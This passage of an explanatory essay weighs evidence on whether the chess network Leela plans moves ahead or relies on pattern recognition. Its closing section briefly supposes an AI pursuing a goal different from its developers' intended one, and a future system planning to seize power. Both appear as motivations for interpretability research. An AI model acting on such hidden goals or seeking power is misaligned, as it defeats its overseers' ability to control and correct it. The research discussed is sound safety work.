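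The results for later moves are somewhat harder to explain by visible threats. In some puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the 5th move's target. By then both sides have changed the position twice, so the final threat is less likely to be visible at the start. It sometimes is, though, as when a player gives up two pieces to open a file that a rook was already in position to reach. The fact that L12H12 is involved in later moves too is therefore stronger evidence against a collection of separate patterns than against a general mechanism that connects sacrifices with threatened squares.

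In Filan's interview, Jenner acknowledged two other weaknesses in the evidence. Even among the filtered puzzles, some show no effect. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find an explanation, but Jenner conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. The team also had no experiment that replaced one plan with another. Subtracting the direction found by the probe often spoils the network's choice, but so do random changes to the activations. Ideally, adding a different future move to the activations would make the network choose a first move that prepares for it. A network that only marks threats might respond similarly, but such a result would at least show that the information acts as a plan and isn't just needed for the network to function.

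### A test with composed problems

To distinguish the two accounts, p.b. first proposed a thought experiment. Suppose an experimenter trains a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but removes one tactical idea from the mate-prediction examples only. In positions with that idea, a network that relies on patterns would play the mating moves without predicting the mate, while one that looks ahead could predict it by following its own moves to the end.

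Jenner's team expected mate prediction to generalise anyway if the missing idea were narrow, since both outputs would be small heads on a shared network. They were much less sure about a broad idea, such as all back-rank mates. If they are right, a network could pass the test because the two outputs share features, so passing wouldn't prove look-ahead.

No one has reported running this experiment, but Leela already has two suitable outputs. If the policy head finds the first move of a mating line because the network has seen the mate, the value head should also rate the position as winning. To check this, p.b. used problems by chess composers, which people design to be hard to guess and which look unlike positions from ordinary games:

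1. Collect 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition.
2. Remove those with invented rules and check the solutions with Stockfish, which leaves 54,424. White moves first and wins in all of them.
3. Keep only the 1,895 in which a single first move wins. In many compositions White is winning anyway and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do.
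4. Run the Leela network on each position, and count a problem as solved if the policy head's top choice is the correct first move.

Of these 1,895 problems, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves, as is usual. Leela finds the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems. p.b. attributed this to intuition on the basis of three other results.

First, longer mates are generally harder for people and search engines, but Leela solves them more often overall than shorter ones. Second, the value head gives White a winning probability of about 40% in the mates Leela solves, regardless of their length, and about 30% in those it misses. The distributions for solved and unsolved problems look similar, with no sign that the network becomes much more confident when it finds the solution. Third, even among solved problems, the average winning probability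 falls to zero when White has far fewer pieces than Black, although White is winning in all of them.

### How much the composed problems show

The result for depth is the weakest of the three. A mate in nine is 17 single turns long, while Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead near seven turns, which corresponds to a mate in four. Under both accounts, Leela can't see the end of longer mates. Among shorter mates, the comparison depends on how the composers worked. The post itself suggests that short problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put something beautiful. In the ordinary mate puzzles that Lin and colleagues used, BT4's success rate does fall as the mates get longer. p.b. expected this trend from look-ahead, but longer puzzles may also be harder for a network that relies on patterns.

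The confidence result is more serious. Suppose the value head gives 95% when the network has seen the mate and 30% when it has guessed. An average of 40% would then mean that it had seen the mate in only about 15% of the problems it solved. This rough calculation suggests that look-ahead all the way to mate can't explain most of Leela's correct answers on these problems.

In the comments on the post, a member of Jenner's team largely agreed, but thought the reason was the choice of problems. Many of these compositions may be too hard for Leela, so that it gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move also looks natural. Jenner and colleagues had used Little Demon 2 to filter out such cases. p.b. replied that such a filter would invite a different objection, since problems chosen to defeat a small network might also defeat a larger one.

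Sandmann and colleagues later reported results on puzzles that passed this kind of filter. The value head's average winning probability is about 41 percentage points higher in the puzzles T82 solves than in the forgotten ones, compared with a gap of 10 points in the composed problems. So in puzzles from ordinary games, finding the right move goes with a much better evaluation. The two groups differ in other ways, including difficulty, so this doesn't prove that finding the move caused the difference.

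Even in the solved puzzles, the value head gives an average of only 63.0%, compared with 88.6% after the correct first move. If the network had fully worked out the line in every solved puzzle, the two figures should be nearly the same. The gap is consistent with a network that has some information about the continuation but doesn't follow it to a definite result.

One would also expect this effect of material if the value head combines many considerations. In nearly all the games it learned from, a side with far fewer pieces lost. Extreme imbalances are common in compositions but rare in games, so the value head may be unreliable in such positions even if other parts of the network represent the mating line. Still, a general algorithm should be most useful in unfamiliar positions like these, where Leela's evaluation mostly follows the material.

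The post acknowledges that its results are consistent with a mixture in which pattern recognition accounts for most of Leela's performance and look-ahead occasionally helps, but it also says that one can rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. Jenner's team objected to "ruling out" because these problems are also a very particular selection. The objection seems right, because results on 1,895 compositions provide little evidence about the sacrifices in Lichess puzzles, where the evidence for look-ahead is strongest.

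The two sides ended the exchange closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The team member thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns. In p.b.'s view, training should reach a point where a network that has learned an algorithm starts to discard stored knowledge, as happens in some toy tasks. Jenner's team didn't see why there should be such a point, but agreed that if there were, Leela would not have reached it.

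They also discussed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach mate. A learned look-ahead algorithm might adapt quickly to the new goal, whereas patterns learned for beating an opponent should help little. The team member expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search. Fast learning would therefore not have changed either side's mind.

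### Unfamiliar positions and other forms of chess

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested generalisation more directly, though in a different network. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, they trained a 270-million-parameter transformer and gave it positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found high-quality moves in unfamiliar puzzles. During training, it first learned to move only its own pieces, which suggests that it learned the rules in parts and then combined them.

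The legal moves show that the network can apply the rules in new settings, but it could do that without considering any future move. (Leela couldn't take this part of the test because its policy head removes illegal moves.) The network's good moves in the unfamiliar puzzles are more relevant, because they are evidence that it knows more than the exact arrangements it has seen. But either look-ahead or patterns that generalise well could explain those moves. Either could also explain Leela's success with more than half of the composed problems.

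Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game. The network adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search explicitly. The gap was smaller in games against Lichess users. A program that searches can use the same procedure from any starting position, so its advantage is consistent with the network relying heavily on familiar structures. But such programs are also stronger in ordinary chess, so the gap is evidence of that reliance only if it is larger in the variant.

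Tests like these bear on the common description of such networks as *amortised planning*, in which a search does the heavy computation before or during training and the network learns to produce similar results with less computation. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a chess transformer along these lines. It estimates the winning chances after each possible move, and a simple program plays the move with the best estimate. Jenner and colleagues note that this network is similar to T82 in architecture and strength, and suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead internally.

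The term describes where the network's ability came from, which is not in dispute. It leaves open whether the network reproduces the search's results by storing patterns, looking ahead or both.

### What fifteen layers can compute

The number of layers limits how many steps Leela's network can carry out in sequence in one pass, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. T82 has 15 layers. The engine can run the network again on every new position and use each result to guide the next step. A search of 600 positions, for instance, passes through 9,000 layers in total (600 × 15).

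Within one layer, however, Leela works on all 64 squares at once, so it could follow several lines side by side, but not all of them. With about 35 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 43,000 lines of three moves (35³), and the whole residual stream contains 49,152 numbers (64 × 768), little more than one per line. Any look-ahead inside the network must therefore concentrate on a few candidates and select them by some quicker method. Even the account most favourable to look-ahead includes a large amount of pattern recognition.

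Fifteen layers are easily enough to compute a short line. In the running example, one attention step could record at h4 that the rook can arrive there, a second could carry the rook's attack from h4 to the king's corner, a third could send back the information that the king has no escape, and L12H12 could pass the result to g6. The pawn's capture would need another step or two.

Longer lines soon use up the network's layers. If each move after the first took two layers, a seven-move line would take 12, and the 13th could carry the result back to the first move. L12H12 is in the 13th layer, and Cruz thinks the 7th move is near the limit. This may well be a coincidence, because no one has measured how many layers Leela needs per move or shown that it works through the moves in order. It might also handle a familiar exchange of several moves in a single step.

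Another difficulty for a network like Leela is that its layers don't share weights. If it learns in layer 3 how a rook attacks along a file, it has to learn this again in layer 9 to use it there. Leela seems to have learned some things repeatedly, since it has about two rook heads per layer. Step-by-step look-ahead would need such copies, but they would also be useful for simpler purposes.

One commenter on Jenner's post saw signs of this difficulty in the results of Ruoss and colleagues, where adding layers seemed to stop helping at about eight. The commenter suggested that an ordinary network has trouble learning deeper look-ahead unless it reuses its weights or has some explicit support for search, but that it should at least be able to examine several lines in parallel. The levelling off could have other causes, such as the training data or the difficulty of training deeper networks.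 In T82, the policy improves most in the last three layers, so this network does use its depth, but that doesn't show what a shallower network could have learned with the same training.

### Networks whose planning is easier to trace

Researchers have found clearer examples of learned planning in simpler settings. Jenner and colleagues cite Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), who identified an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. This result makes it more plausible that a transformer like Leela could learn something similar. But Jenner and colleagues expect an equally detailed account of Leela to be much harder to obtain, because both the network and the game are far more complex.

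The tasks also differ in which solutions work well. Jenner and colleagues noted in their preprint that networks in this earlier line of research can solve their tasks with a single simple algorithm. Knowing which paths were right in other trees is of little help in finding a path through a new one, whereas a chess sacrifice that worked in a thousand similar positions will probably work again. The path-finding result therefore shows that training can produce a planning algorithm for a task with few useful shortcuts, unlike chess, which has many.

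The other examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a careless push can make the level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied networks that play it, and Jenner and colleagues say that early versions of both projects used linear probes to demonstrate look-ahead. These networks are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights repeatedly, so they can reuse a procedure for working out one step to work out the next. Leela can't do this. An experimenter can also let a recurrent network run for extra steps before it acts and see whether its choices improve. Leela can't be tested this way because it always stops after 15 layers.

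For these reasons, evidence of planning in a Sokoban network isn't enough to show that Leela plans. But it does show that a network can learn to represent its own future moves through ordinary training, without being designed to, which makes the weaker claim about Leela less surprising.

### How much the result matters for AI safety

At the start of the LessWrong post, Jenner calls the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He estimated that about 35% of his motivation was to gain experience in understanding complex algorithms inside networks at a high level. Another 10% was to give others a simple but real example of learned search to study, and 10% was to find out whether learned search arises naturally. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun.

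Safety researchers are interested in learned search mainly because they worry that a network might contain a general search procedure together with an explicit representation of a goal. If that goal differed from the one its developers intended, the network could pursue it competently in new situations. More hopefully, researchers might also be able to find where the network stores its goal and change it. Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains this kind of search. Leela could look ahead in chess without any part of the network representing the goal of winning, since training could have built that goal into thousands of specific preferences.

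A more enthusiastic commenter suggested that if the method worked on future AI systems, people could read out the later actions that justify a system's current ones, and so learn whether it was planning to seize power, even if it had no explicit representation of a goal. Jenner accepted that an explicit goal might matter less for safety than his post had implied, but gave several reasons why the method might not carry over. Chess favours look-ahead unusually strongly, and its states and actions are simple and known exactly. The experiments used a narrow set of positions, and the mechanisms seem much less common in random ones. A stronger engine can also supply the correct reason for each move, so the researchers knew which future line to look for. With a system that acts in the real world, they might not have even one example where they knew for certain why it acted.

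In Filan's interview, Jenner said that planning in a language model might look quite different from look-ahead in Leela, where the signs are unusually clean. He thought similar work on language models would be much harder, but closer to what matters for safety. He also guessed that look-ahead is always active in Leela to some extent, because it is probably hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely. But he guessed that it often has little influence because simpler heuristics have already determined the move.

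Even for Leela, he doubted that the results would answer the kind of question that matters for safety, such as whether the network is trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually coincides with winning. He wrote that the experiments so far would not have revealed the difference, but he was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work on Leela could.
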